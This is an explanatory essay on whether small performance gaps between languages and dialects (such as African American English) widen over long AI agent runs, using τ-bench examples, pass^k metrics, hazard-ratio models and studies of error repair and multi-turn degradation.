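# Do small language and dialect gaps grow over long AI agent runs?

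## The question and what it takes to answer it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, reading the results and talking with a user. Companies use agents for customer service, programming, research and office work. The models handle some languages and dialects better than others. They usually handle English best, and standard English better than its other dialects. The difference may be small on a single question, but an agent makes many decisions, and later ones depend on earlier ones. This is a reason to expect small differences to add up to large ones by the end of a task, though there are also reasons to expect the opposite.

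### One order, two customers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks in which they work as customer service assistants. In one task, a customer has received an order of five items and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The shop's rules let the agent call the exchange tool only once per order, so it must have a full list of the items to exchange before it acts.

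The paper reproduces a run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year. The agent identifies the customer and asks what to exchange, and the customer starts with the keyboard. The agent fetches the order and the catalogue, offers two models, and confirms the swap with the customer. At its eighth step, it calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". Then the customer brings up the thermostat. The agent finds the right model, gets the customer's approval, and calls the exchange tool again at its thirteenth step. The tool returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered. The steps between the two calls were all sensible, but none of them could have made the second exchange succeed.

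The customer was a language model writing standard English, so dialect played no part in this. Its first message mentioned "a couple of exchanges", which gave the agent a warning.

Now suppose two people make the same request. One writes, in Standard American English, "I need to exchange my items from this order." The other speaks African American English (many studies call it African American Vernacular English, or AAVE) and writes "my item", meaning several. *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication*, a study that used language models to simulate patients who speak AAVE, lists unmarked plurals like this among the dialect's features. An agent that reads the sentence as standard English counts one item. The mistake isn't visible at first, because the agent still looks up the right order and the right keyboard, but it does damage at step eight.

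Translation can remove the same cue. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a set of English agent tasks into ten languages and had linguists read some of the runs. The linguists traced the most consequential unwanted actions in Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian to missing articles and plural marking.

The misread word may still do little harm. The shop's policy also requires the agent to remind customers to confirm that they have named every item. An agent that does so at step seven learns about the thermostat, and the misreading adds only one message to the conversation. Whether the customer loses a few seconds or half the order depends on what happens between the misreading and the irreversible action.

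### Steps, turns and runs

A *step* is one decision by the agent, usually a tool call or a reply. A *turn* is one message between the user and the agent. A turn may contain several steps, as when the agent looks up an order and a product before it answers. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, from first request to end state, and is also called a "trajectory", "episode" or "trial". The keyboard run had fourteen steps (seven tool calls and seven replies) and fifteen turns.

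That is typical of the benchmark. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave τ-bench's shop tasks, including a close variant of this one, to people in four countries. Their conversations averaged about fifteen turns and between seven and eight tool calls. τ-bench stops any run after thirty steps, so its evidence concerns fairly short runs, and a claim about agents that work for hours needs other support.

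Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the model together with its harness, the software that passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls. The harness can matter a lot, as Caciolai's team found when one model scored near zero under their usual harness and they had to switch it to a different one. Anyone comparing two groups of users therefore has to use the same model and harness for both.

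### How a benchmark scores a run

Anthropic also distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. The transcript may end with the agent telling the customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

τ-bench scores outcomes. Its designers wrote each customer's instructions so that, under the shop's policy, only one end state is correct, and they recorded the database changes that lead there. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the expected one. It also searches the agent's replies for any facts the customer asked for, such as a refund of "54.04". A run gets a 1 if it passes both checks and a 0 otherwise. The *task success rate* is the average of these scores over runs and tasks.

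The method is attractive for comparing dialects because customers can phrase a request however they like without changing the target. It is also strict, giving the keyboard run a 0, the same as a run that exchanged nothing. But it can be too lenient. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the policy by changing the order without asking for confirmation and still get a 1.

The rules have changed between releases. In the March 2026 version of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, most shop tasks formally combine the database check with statements that a language model judges, though only 40 tasks contain any such statements, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026). Sierra, the company behind the series, has since released τ³-bench with corrections to existing tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that some models now come close to a perfect score on τ²-bench, so GPT-4o's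 results from 2024 are a poor guide to current agents.

Final-state scoring has a more basic limit for this question, which is that it doesn't show when a run went wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench partly because its long dialogues allow researchers to measure how errors accumulate over turns, but the final score alone doesn't measure this. A score of 0 for the keyboard run doesn't show what happened at step eight. To find where two groups' results diverge, researchers have to record whether each run is still correct at fixed points inside the task, called *checkpoints*.

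### pass@k and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. Researchers therefore run each task several times and summarise the results in one of two ways. The metric *pass@k* counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds, while *pass^k* counts it only if all k succeed. *pass@k* suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as programming. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* for customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and it should work every time.

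If an agent has a 75% chance of completing any given task and tries it three times, the chance that all three runs succeed (pass^3) is 42%, in Anthropic's example. The chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 98%. Both figures assume that every task is equally hard for the agent. If it instead completes three-quarters of the tasks every time and never completes the rest, pass^3 and pass@3 are both 75%.

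The choice of measure changes the apparent size of a language gap. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of single runs for English speakers and 80% for another group, again with equally hard tasks. The gap is ten percentage points on a single run, less than one point on pass@3 (99.9% against 99.2%), and almost 22 points on pass^3 (72.9% against 51.2%). A real agent showed the same pattern in tests by Caciolai and colleagues, whose headline measure is pass@3.

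The k in these measures counts repeated attempts at the same task, not steps within an attempt. A gap that widens from pass^1 to pass^3 is therefore not evidence that errors build up from step to step.

### Languages, dialects and accents

Mandarin and English are different languages. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, while an accent involves only pronunciation. Accents are therefore relevant to voice agents but not to agents that work from typed text.

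Dialect grammar can be harder to spot than a foreign language because the words look familiar. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found that the models of the time coped with "ain't" and double negatives but struggled with forms that look like standard English and mean something slightly different. "Been" can be misread in this way. In "They been left", an example from *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), it places the leaving in the distant past. By the same pattern, a customer who writes "I been sent the watch back" returned it long ago, but a reader who assumes standard English with a missing "have" will conclude that the shop sent the watch to the customer. In speech, stress helps to mark this use of "been", as Yu and Farinella describe in *Variability in the prosodic realization of remote past in African American English*, but typing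 removes the stress.

Such sentences illustrate a mechanism but don't show how often it operates. Speakers move between dialect and standard English, and many lean toward the standard in formal settings, which may include a message to a shop. Most tests of dialect bias have used synthetic, stylised or out-of-context text, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026).

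A *low-resource language* is one with little text available for training models, however many people speak it. The term can also apply to a dialect. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (Dacon, 2022) uses it for African American English.

Languages and dialects also appear in different parts of a run. When researchers translate a benchmark, the other language may appear in the request, the emails the agent searches and the text it has to write, so performance could drop at any step. A dialect usually appears only in the user's messages. The tool results are the same for every user, and a disadvantage may come from the two or three steps where the agent interprets what the user wants.

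### Three claims that need separate evidence

The question, then, is whether the difference in completed tasks between two groups of users increases with the number of steps. People who say that language gaps "compound" may mean any of the following:

- **A per-step gap exists.** A single step goes right less often for one group than for the reference group (the language or variety that serves as the standard of comparison).
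- **A task gap exists.** The agent completes a smaller share of whole tasks for that group.
- **The task gap grows with length.** It is larger on long tasks than on short ones because the long tasks have more steps.

Agents can make more errors per step in one language or dialect than in another and still complete as many tasks, if they catch those errors in time. A gap in task success can also come entirely from the opening request, in which case adding ten more tool calls will not widen it. A large gap on long tasks does not show that the gap grows, since it may be just as large on short ones.

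Even a comparison of short and long tasks can mislead, because longer tasks tend to differ in more than length. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse on shop tasks that required more database changes, but those tasks also contain more requests to understand and more rules to remember. If a dialect gap turned out larger on them, the cause could be the extra steps or the extra sentences the agent might misread.

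The answer also depends on the scale. Here are some invented success rates:

| | Reference group | Other group | Difference | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Long tasks | 60% | 48% | 12 points | 0.80 | 1.3 |

The gap more than doubled in percentage points, but the ratio of failures fell from 2 to 1.3. Both measures are correct, so reporting only one determines whether the gap appears to grow or shrink.

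A further measure compares groups at each step of a run. The *hazard* is the chance that a run fails for good at the next step, given that it has not failed yet, and the *hazard ratio* is one group's hazard divided by the reference group's. The gap in points can widen over a task while this ratio stays flat, because the same inequality applies over more steps. If the ratio rises, later steps are more unequal than earlier ones, which would point to a different problem and probably a different remedy.

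This matters in practice because most of the available evidence comes from single answers. Caciolai and colleagues observe that developers of leading agents still test languages other than English mainly with one-question, one-answer exams, when they report such tests at all. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent in Jakarta or Nairobi may have only a gap of a few points on such an exam to go by. That figure understates the gap users will experience if early misreadings tend to become permanent, as in the keyboard run, and overstates it if agents usually ask the extra question and recover. The exam score can't show which is the case, because an exam has no later steps where a mistake could cause further problems or be corrected.

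## What a per-step gap predicts for a whole task

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its decisions right for the reference group and 98% for another group. Predicting the share of tasks it completes for each group requires an assumption about how steps combine. The simplest assumption is that every step for a given group is equally likely to go right, one step has no effect on the next, and a single mistake ruins the run.

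### Multiplying the steps

If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p^n. With p = 0.99, an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 61% of fifty-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks.

People have drawn opposite lessons from this. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, one of whose slides had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the argument around: if small error rates ruin long tasks, then small improvements in accuracy should make much longer tasks possible. They asked how long a task can get before the success rate drops to some chosen level s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking natural logarithms gives the length H:

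H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With the answer rounded up to a whole step, success falls below one half at 69 steps for an agent with 99% accuracy per step, and at 693 steps for one with 99.9%. The improvement is less than one percentage point, but it removes nine errors out of ten, so the agent can handle tasks about ten times as long. Tasks must be much shorter if the required success rate is higher. For the 99% agent to succeed 95% of the time, they can be no longer than five steps.

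Sinha and colleagues had successive models in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to two groups of people who use one model.

Researchers treat p^n as a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents can recover from errors, and that dependence between errors can push the true success rate well above or below p^n. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on chains of software requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the parts when it attempted them separately. If the steps were independent, it would pass about 35% of chains of twenty parts. It passed 72.7%, partly because the grading of a chain skips some intermediate checks. Judging whether an observed gap is surprising requires p^n, which gives the result to expect if the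 gap only multiplies from step to step, but p^n doesn't forecast how a particular agent will perform.

### An agent's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to real results from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people took to do each one. It also estimated each agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

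Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in each minute of that human time. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing another twice as long.

If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent METR had then tested, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord judged this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the estimates.

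Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. This curve allows the hazard to rise or fall over a task, and the hazard fell for every model. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a curve can't show whether the hazard falls within each task, because a collection of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce exactly the same curve. The half-life may therefore hold for each task but not for the collection.

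Ord's version is useful for comparing groups because it doesn't depend on how the task is divided. An hour of work carries the same risk whether it is counted as one step or sixty. Step counts for agents are somewhat arbitrary (a lookup and a reply could be one step or two), so a good measure of disadvantage shouldn't depend on them, but the per-step gap in percentage points does. If every two steps are merged into one, success rates of 99% and 98% become about 98% and 96%. The gap almost doubles even though the agent hasn't changed, while the hazard ratio stays at about 2.

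### Two groups, one percentage point apart

With 99% accuracy per step for the reference group and 98% for the other group, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Reference group completes | Other group completes | Gap in points | Reference rate divided by other rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 24.1 | 1.66 |
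| 69 | 50.0% | 24.8% | 25.2 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 | 2.76 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.8% | 11.6 | 7.62 |

The first few rows show the compounding people worry about. A one-point gap per step grows to almost nine points over ten steps and 24 over fifty. The gap peaks at 69 steps and falls to less than half its peak by 200 steps.

For example, if each group starts with 1,000 runs, 10 fail in the reference group at the first step and 20 fail in the other group, so the gap widens. After step 69, the reference group has 500 runs still going and the other group has 248. At the next step, 1% of the 500 and 2% of the 248 fail, which is about five runs in each group, so the gap stays about the same. From then on, more runs fail per step in the reference group because it has more left, and the gap narrows. At step 101, nearly four runs fail in the reference group and fewer than three in the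 other.

The ratio in the last column grows by about 1% per step for as long as the task lasts, because each step multiplies it by 0.99/0.98. The ratio of failure rates falls from 2 at the first step to 1.13 at step 200, when most runs in both groups have failed.

All these trends come from a constant per-step disadvantage. A researcher who compared tasks of 10 and 50 steps would find that the gap nearly triples, while one who compared tasks of 100 and 200 steps would find that it halves. Neither result would show that the agent treats the other group differently in late steps than in early ones.

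### The largest possible gap

The 25-point peak follows from the hazard ratio, k (unrelated to the k in pass^k, which counts repeated runs). Here k is 2, because the other group's error rate is 2% and the reference group's is 1%. The exact value for separate steps is ln(0.98)/ln(0.99), or 2.01, but the difference hardly matters when errors are rare.

Let x be the reference group's success rate at some task length. Facing twice the hazard is like doing the task twice over, so when k is 2 the other group's success rate is x squared. For any k it is x^k, and the gap is

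x − x^k

The gap is zero when x is 1, since very short tasks succeed for everyone, and zero again when x is 0, since very long ones fail for everyone. It is largest in between, at the point where its slope, 1 − k·x^(k−1), equals zero. That happens when the reference group's success rate is k^(−1/(k−1)). Putting this value back into the formula gives

largest gap = k^(−1/(k−1)) − k^(−k/(k−1))

The largest gap in task completion depends only on the hazard ratio, not on the number of steps or the accuracy per step. If the other group makes twice as many errors, the gap peaks at 25 percentage points, when the reference group completes half its tasks and the other group completes a quarter. The peak is 14.8 points with 1.5 times the errors and about 3.5 points with 1.1 times the errors.

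Under this model, then, a small relative difference in errors can't turn into a large gap in points. A small difference in *accuracy* can, if errors are rare to begin with. Each pair below differs by one percentage point per step:

| Reference group, per step | Other group, per step | Hazard ratio | Largest gap in points | Steps at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 1.1 | 3.7 | 9 |
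| 99% | 98% | 2.0 | 25.2 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 11.1 | 71.6 | 239 |

The other group makes 11 errors for every 10 the reference group makes in the top row, and 11 for every one in the bottom row. A one-point gap between languages can therefore be trivial or severe, so any claim about the gap needs to include the error rates.

The formula can also be used to check claims about compounding. A 20-point gap in completed tasks requires a hazard ratio of at least 1.7. Errors that are 10% more frequent at each step would leave more than 16 points of that gap unexplained, so there must be another cause. The agent may misread some requests at the start, the disadvantage may grow during the run, or the benchmark may be flawed.

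This ceiling needs fewer assumptions than the rest of the model. It doesn't require all steps to be equally hard, only that the ratio of hazards stays the same, so steps may get riskier or safer during the run as long as they do so in proportion for both groups. Mixing easy and hard tasks can't push the gap above the ceiling either, because an average of gaps can't exceed the largest of them. Ord's change of mind therefore doesn't affect the ceiling. But if the hazard ratio rises during the run, the ceiling for a higher k applies.

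Better models move the peak gap to longer tasks without shrinking it. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors for both groups, so accuracy per step rises to 99.9% and 99.8%. On fifty-step tasks, the gap drops from 24.1 points to 4.6. A company that tracks one benchmark of fixed length would conclude that it had nearly closed the gap. But the other group still has twice the error rate, and the gap still reaches 25 points on tasks of 693 steps. People give better agents longer tasks, so many users may end up near the peak again. Some models now get close-to-perfect scores on τ²-bench, which leaves little room for a gap in points, whatever the hazard ratio.

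### The same gap as shorter tasks or older models

The disadvantage can also be expressed by comparing task lengths at the same success rate. By the formula for H, the other group's task length at any success rate is ln(p)/ln(q) times the reference group's, where q is the other group's accuracy per step. This fraction equals 1/k.

In the example, the reference group's success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps and the other group's after about 34. For a success rate of 80%, the lengths are 22 and 11 steps. Speakers of the other language can expect the same reliability only on tasks about half as long. This ratio is easier to interpret than the gap in percentage points, which peaks at some task length and depends on which tasks the tester chose.

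It also allows a comparison with the pace of progress. As Ord pointed out, halving an agent's hazard doubles the length of task it can do at every success rate. A group with a hazard ratio of 2 is therefore one doubling behind, in the position the reference group was in when agents could handle tasks half as long. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, task lengths on METR's largely software-based tests now double about every 3.6 months. The lag is then

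3.6 × log2(k) months

where log2(k) is the number of doublings that make up k. A hazard ratio of 2 gives a lag of 3.6 months, 1.5 gives about two months, and 1.1 gives about two weeks.

This is an illustration and does not measure the gap for any language. It applies a trend from software tasks to other work and assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same from one model to the next. The lag also depends as much on the speed of progress as on inequality. At the doubling time of seven months that METR reported in 2025, a hazard ratio of 2 would have meant a lag of seven months. Faster progress has since halved that lag without any improvement in how well agents work for the other group relative to the first.

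The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, but the lag calculation doesn't use them.

A more serious problem is that doubling a task's length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI as they lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. A time horizon half as long may matter little in one range but be a serious limitation in another.

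The figures above depend on whether the hazard declines within each task, which is disputed. If it falls as steeply as Hamilton's curve suggests, the early part of a task carries most of the risk, so shortening the task removes less of it. To offset a doubled hazard, the other group would then have to cut its tasks to less than a third of their length instead of half, and the lag would be six months instead of 3.6. If each task instead has its own constant hazard, which Zhao showed is possible, the original figures hold.

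### Three patterns

The analysis so far assumes that the disadvantage is the same at every step. The ratio of the two success rates can be used to test this assumption. Each step multiplies the ratio by some factor, so a constant disadvantage adds the same amount to its logarithm at every step. The gap in percentage points is less useful for this test because it rises and then falls as the task gets longer, even when the disadvantage is constant.

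We can compare the groups by dividing the reference group's success rate by the other group's and plotting the logarithm of the result against the number of steps in the task. The plot can follow three basic patterns.

The plot may be *flat*, meaning that the other group's completion rate is the same fraction of the reference group's at every task length. This happens if the harm occurs only when the agent first reads the request. If the agent misreads "my item" badly enough to fail the task in some share of the other group's conversations, but treats everyone alike afterwards, extra steps end the same proportion of each group's remaining runs.

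It may be a *straight line* that rises from zero. This is the p^n model with two groups, where the other group has the same disadvantage at every step. One might expect this shape when the other language appears throughout the task, in the request, the emails the agent searches and the documents it writes.

The disadvantage may also follow an *upward curve*, where later steps add more to it than earlier ones did, for instance because mistakes already in the conversation make further mistakes more likely. In that case, the hazard ratio rises during the run.

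In the invented figures below, the agent is 99% accurate at every step for the reference group. For group A, it misreads 18% of requests at the start, which makes those tasks fail, but is otherwise as accurate as for the reference group. For group B, it is 98% accurate at every step. For group C, it starts out almost as accurate as for the reference group, but its error rate rises steadily, to about 3% at step 20 and 9% at step 80. The logarithm of the ratio is in brackets.

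| Steps | Reference group | Group A (flat) | Group B (straight line) | Group C (upward curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 73.8% (0.20) | 81.7% (0.10) | 86.0% (0.05) |
| 20 | 81.8% | 66.8% (0.20) | 66.8% (0.20) | 66.8% (0.20) |
| 40 | 66.9% | 54.6% (0.20) | 44.6% (0.41) | 29.7% (0.81) |
| 80 | 44.8% | 36.5% (0.20) | 19.9% (0.81) | 1.7% (3.25) |

A benchmark of twenty-step tasks would give all three groups the same score, 15 points below the reference group. But on eighty-step tasks, group A completes more than a third and group C almost none. Asking the user one question at the start to confirm what they want could remove most of group A's disadvantage but would do little for group B.

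Group A's gap shrinks from about 17 percentage points at ten steps to 8 at eighty, because fewer of the reference group's runs succeed on longer tasks, while group B's gap grows to 25 points. Group C is the only group whose underlying disadvantage gets worse as the run goes on.

Real results may combine the patterns. If the agent misreads some requests and also makes more errors at each later step, the plot is a straight line that starts above zero. Its starting height measures the harm from misread requests, and its slope measures the harm added per step.

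In the invented example from the earlier comparison of scales, the two groups' success rates were 95% and 90% on short tasks, and 60% and 48% on long ones. The gap grows from 5 points to 12, but this is less than it would grow if a constant per-step disadvantage compounded. A per-step disadvantage that explained the short-task gap would leave the second group with a success rate of only 35% on long tasks, not 48%. If the two sets of tasks differed only in length, this would suggest that the harm is concentrated near the start of the run.

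## When errors are not independent

The p^n model assumes that every mistake is final, that a mistake has no effect on later steps, and that all steps are equally hard. Real agents fix some mistakes, may make more after a bad start, and work on tasks that differ in difficulty. These differences from the model can widen or narrow a language gap, and some change how to read a plot of the gap against task length.

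### Repairing mistakes

Suppose an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors before they do lasting damage. Only the unrepaired errors can end a run, so the effective hazard is

e(1 − r)

Suppose the agent errs on 2% of steps for both groups, but repairs 80% of its errors for the reference group and 60% for the other group. Unrepaired errors then occur on 0.4% of steps for the reference group and 0.8% for the other. After 100 steps, about 67% of the reference group's runs have no unrepaired errors, compared with 45% of the other group's. A test made of single questions would miss this gap because the error rate per step is the same for both groups.

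The hazard ratio depends on the share of errors left unrepaired. Here the agent repairs 80% of errors for one group and 60% for the other, leaving 20% and 40% unrepaired, which gives a ratio of 2. Repair rates of 95% and 90% also give a ratio of 2, while rates of 20% and 15% give only 1.06. A small difference in repair rates therefore matters more as agents get better at repairing errors.

If the agent repairs errors equally well for both groups, the hazard ratio doesn't change. In the earlier example, errors occurred on 1% of steps for the reference group and 2% for the other. If the agent repairs 80% of them in both groups, the gap on fifty-step tasks falls from 24 points to 9. The gap still reaches 25 points, but on tasks of about 350 steps instead of 69.

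To repair a mistake, an agent has to notice it before taking an action that makes it permanent. In the keyboard exchange, the agent had to learn about the thermostat before its eighth step. Suppose that at each step after a mistake, the agent has an 8% chance of noticing it and a 2% chance of making it permanent. It then repairs 80% of its mistakes. If the warning signs are harder to read in another language and the chance of noticing drops to 3%, it repairs 60%. Slower noticing could thus produce the whole gap in the first example.

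Agents generally seem to be slow to notice their own mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agents that operate computer programs in workflows of more than 60 steps. The researchers gave each of six models runs in which that model had already gone wrong, with no hint that it had. The models noticed the problem in only 20% to 38% of cases, after an average of 9 to 42 steps depending on the model. Most of the original mistakes were poor decisions that triggered no warning on the screen, rather than slips such as a misplaced click. Similarly, when an agent misreads a plural and looks up the right order with the wrong plan, the shop's tools return no error.

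No one seems to have measured agents' repair rates by language, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found large drops in accuracy in low-resource languages such as Bengali, but also signs that models may still carry internal signals of their own uncertainty. An agent could in principle use such signals to decide when to check its work, but their presence wouldn't show that agents do so equally often in every language.

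Repair also takes extra steps. On one shopping benchmark in *BabelArena* (2026), a set of multilingual agent tests, runs in low-resource languages used 1.14 to 1.71 times as many turns and 1.31 to 1.80 times as many tool calls as English runs of the same tasks. Some of this extra work may have rescued runs that would otherwise have failed, but each step is another chance to fail. At the same hazard per step, a group that needs 1.5 times as many steps is as likely to fail as a group with a hazard ratio of 1.5 and the original number of steps, and the gap can reach 14.8 points. On another benchmark in the same study, however, the number of turns was similar across languages.

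### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A classical result in machine learning shows how quickly errors can multiply when one leads to another. Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a program that learns a task by imitating an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert would encounter. One error can take the program into a situation that never came up in training, where it may keep making errors until the task ends. An early error can therefore lead to errors on almost every step of the task. Ross and Bagnell showed that the expected number of errors over a task of T steps can grow in proportion to εT².

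For example, suppose ε is 1% for one group and 2% for another, and every step after the first error goes wrong. Over ten steps, the agent makes an average of 0.5 wrong steps for the first group and 1.0 for the second. Over twenty steps, the averages are 2.0 and 3.7. Doubling the length of the run more than triples the difference between the groups.

But this is a worst case, and it counts wrong steps, not failed tasks. On a benchmark that gives a 0 for any lasting error, a run with thirty wrong steps scores the same as a run with one. The chance of failure is then at most εT, which grows only in proportion to the length of the run, so the quadratic result is not evidence that gaps in task completion grow with the square of the number of steps. It matters where damage accumulates, for instance if an agent keeps sending wrong refunds.

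Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) also found a remedy, which is to train the program on the situations its own errors lead to. Its total loss then grows only in proportion to T, provided that an expert could recover from an error with little extra loss. An agent that has practised recovery mainly in English might lack some of this protection in other languages, but that is speculation.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models make more errors after they have already made some. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

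All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, the best model in this first experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is higher than the model's error rate on the first step, so its accuracy must have declined.

A longer history might cause such a decline regardless of its content. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, including for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this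 *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. This could be because their training rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, or because they work out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the agent doesn't need the older ones.

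Agents that reason may therefore escape much of this effect, but the experiment used only one artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites more precise figures for a coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop is probably because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

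Self-conditioning can't widen a gap in task completion if the first error already ruins the run. It matters when the agent repairs an error but the error stays in the history and makes others more likely. Suppose that each repaired error adds c to the chance of an error at every later step. When errors are rare, the share of runs that survive n steps is approximately

[r + (1 − r) · exp(cn)]^(−e/c)

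The initial error rate e appears only in the exponent, so doubling it squares the success rate, as it does in the simple model. The table uses error rates of 1% and 2%, an 80% repair rate for both groups, and a c of either zero or two percentage points:

| Steps | Reference group, no feedback | Other group, no feedback | Reference group, with feedback | Other group, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
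| 50 | 90% | 82% | 86% | 74% |
| 100 | 82% | 67% | 66% | 44% |
| 200 | 67% | 45% | 29% | 9% |

At 100 steps, feedback widens the gap from 15 points to about 22. At 200 steps it changes the gap little, because few runs in either group survive that long. Feedback makes the gap peak sooner but no higher, because it raises the hazard by the same proportion in both groups, keeping the hazard ratio at 2.

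This complicates the test in the previous section. Here the logarithm of the ratio of success rates triples between 100 and 200 steps, so it curves upward even though the two groups are no more unequal at later steps than at earlier ones. Researchers need to compare the two groups' hazards directly before concluding from such a curve that the disadvantage itself gets worse. The hazard ratio would rise if earlier errors did more harm in one language than in another. Sinha and colleagues' experiment can't show whether they do, because it used only English words.

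Errors can trap an agent in a loop of further errors. The survey *The Horizon Gap* describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending machine business over very long runs. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely got out. How full the model's context window was (the limit on how much text it can process at once) didn't explain when this happened. The survey concludes that when errors aren't independent, runs split into those that go fine and those that derail, rather than declining more gently.

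If outcomes split this way, the language gap depends on how often each group's runs derail. If one group's runs were slightly more likely to derail, its typical run would barely change, but the group could complete many fewer tasks. By its own account, the survey under-represents work not written in English, and the findings it reports don't show whether derailment depends on the user's language.

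### Requests spread over several messages

Repairing a misunderstanding often means asking the user a question, which makes the conversation longer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the original instruction in one message.

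Splitting the instructions did little harm by itself. When the researchers sent all the pieces together, models kept 95% of their original performance. The rest of the loss came from spreading the pieces over turns. Models tended to guess the missing details, give a complete answer too early, and then keep relying on it when new information contradicted it. Their best runs were only moderately worse, but the difference between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The two reasoning models in the study did no better than the others, unlike the reasoning models in the adding task. Evidently, a model that can ignore a wrong total can still fail to drop a wrong assumption about what a user wants.

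The loss hardly grew with the number of turns. In a smaller experiment with two models and 31 instructions, splitting a request into two messages did about as much harm as splitting it into eight. This fits a loss that stays roughly flat after the first split better than one that compounds steadily.

How longer conversations affect a language gap depends on which group has them. Suppose an agent succeeds for 90% of one group and 80% of another when people make their request in a single message. If everyone instead spreads their request over several messages and both rates fall by 39%, they become 55% and 49%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to six. But if only the second group has to use several messages, the gap grows to 41 points. Clarifying questions can therefore repair misunderstandings but also create new problems.

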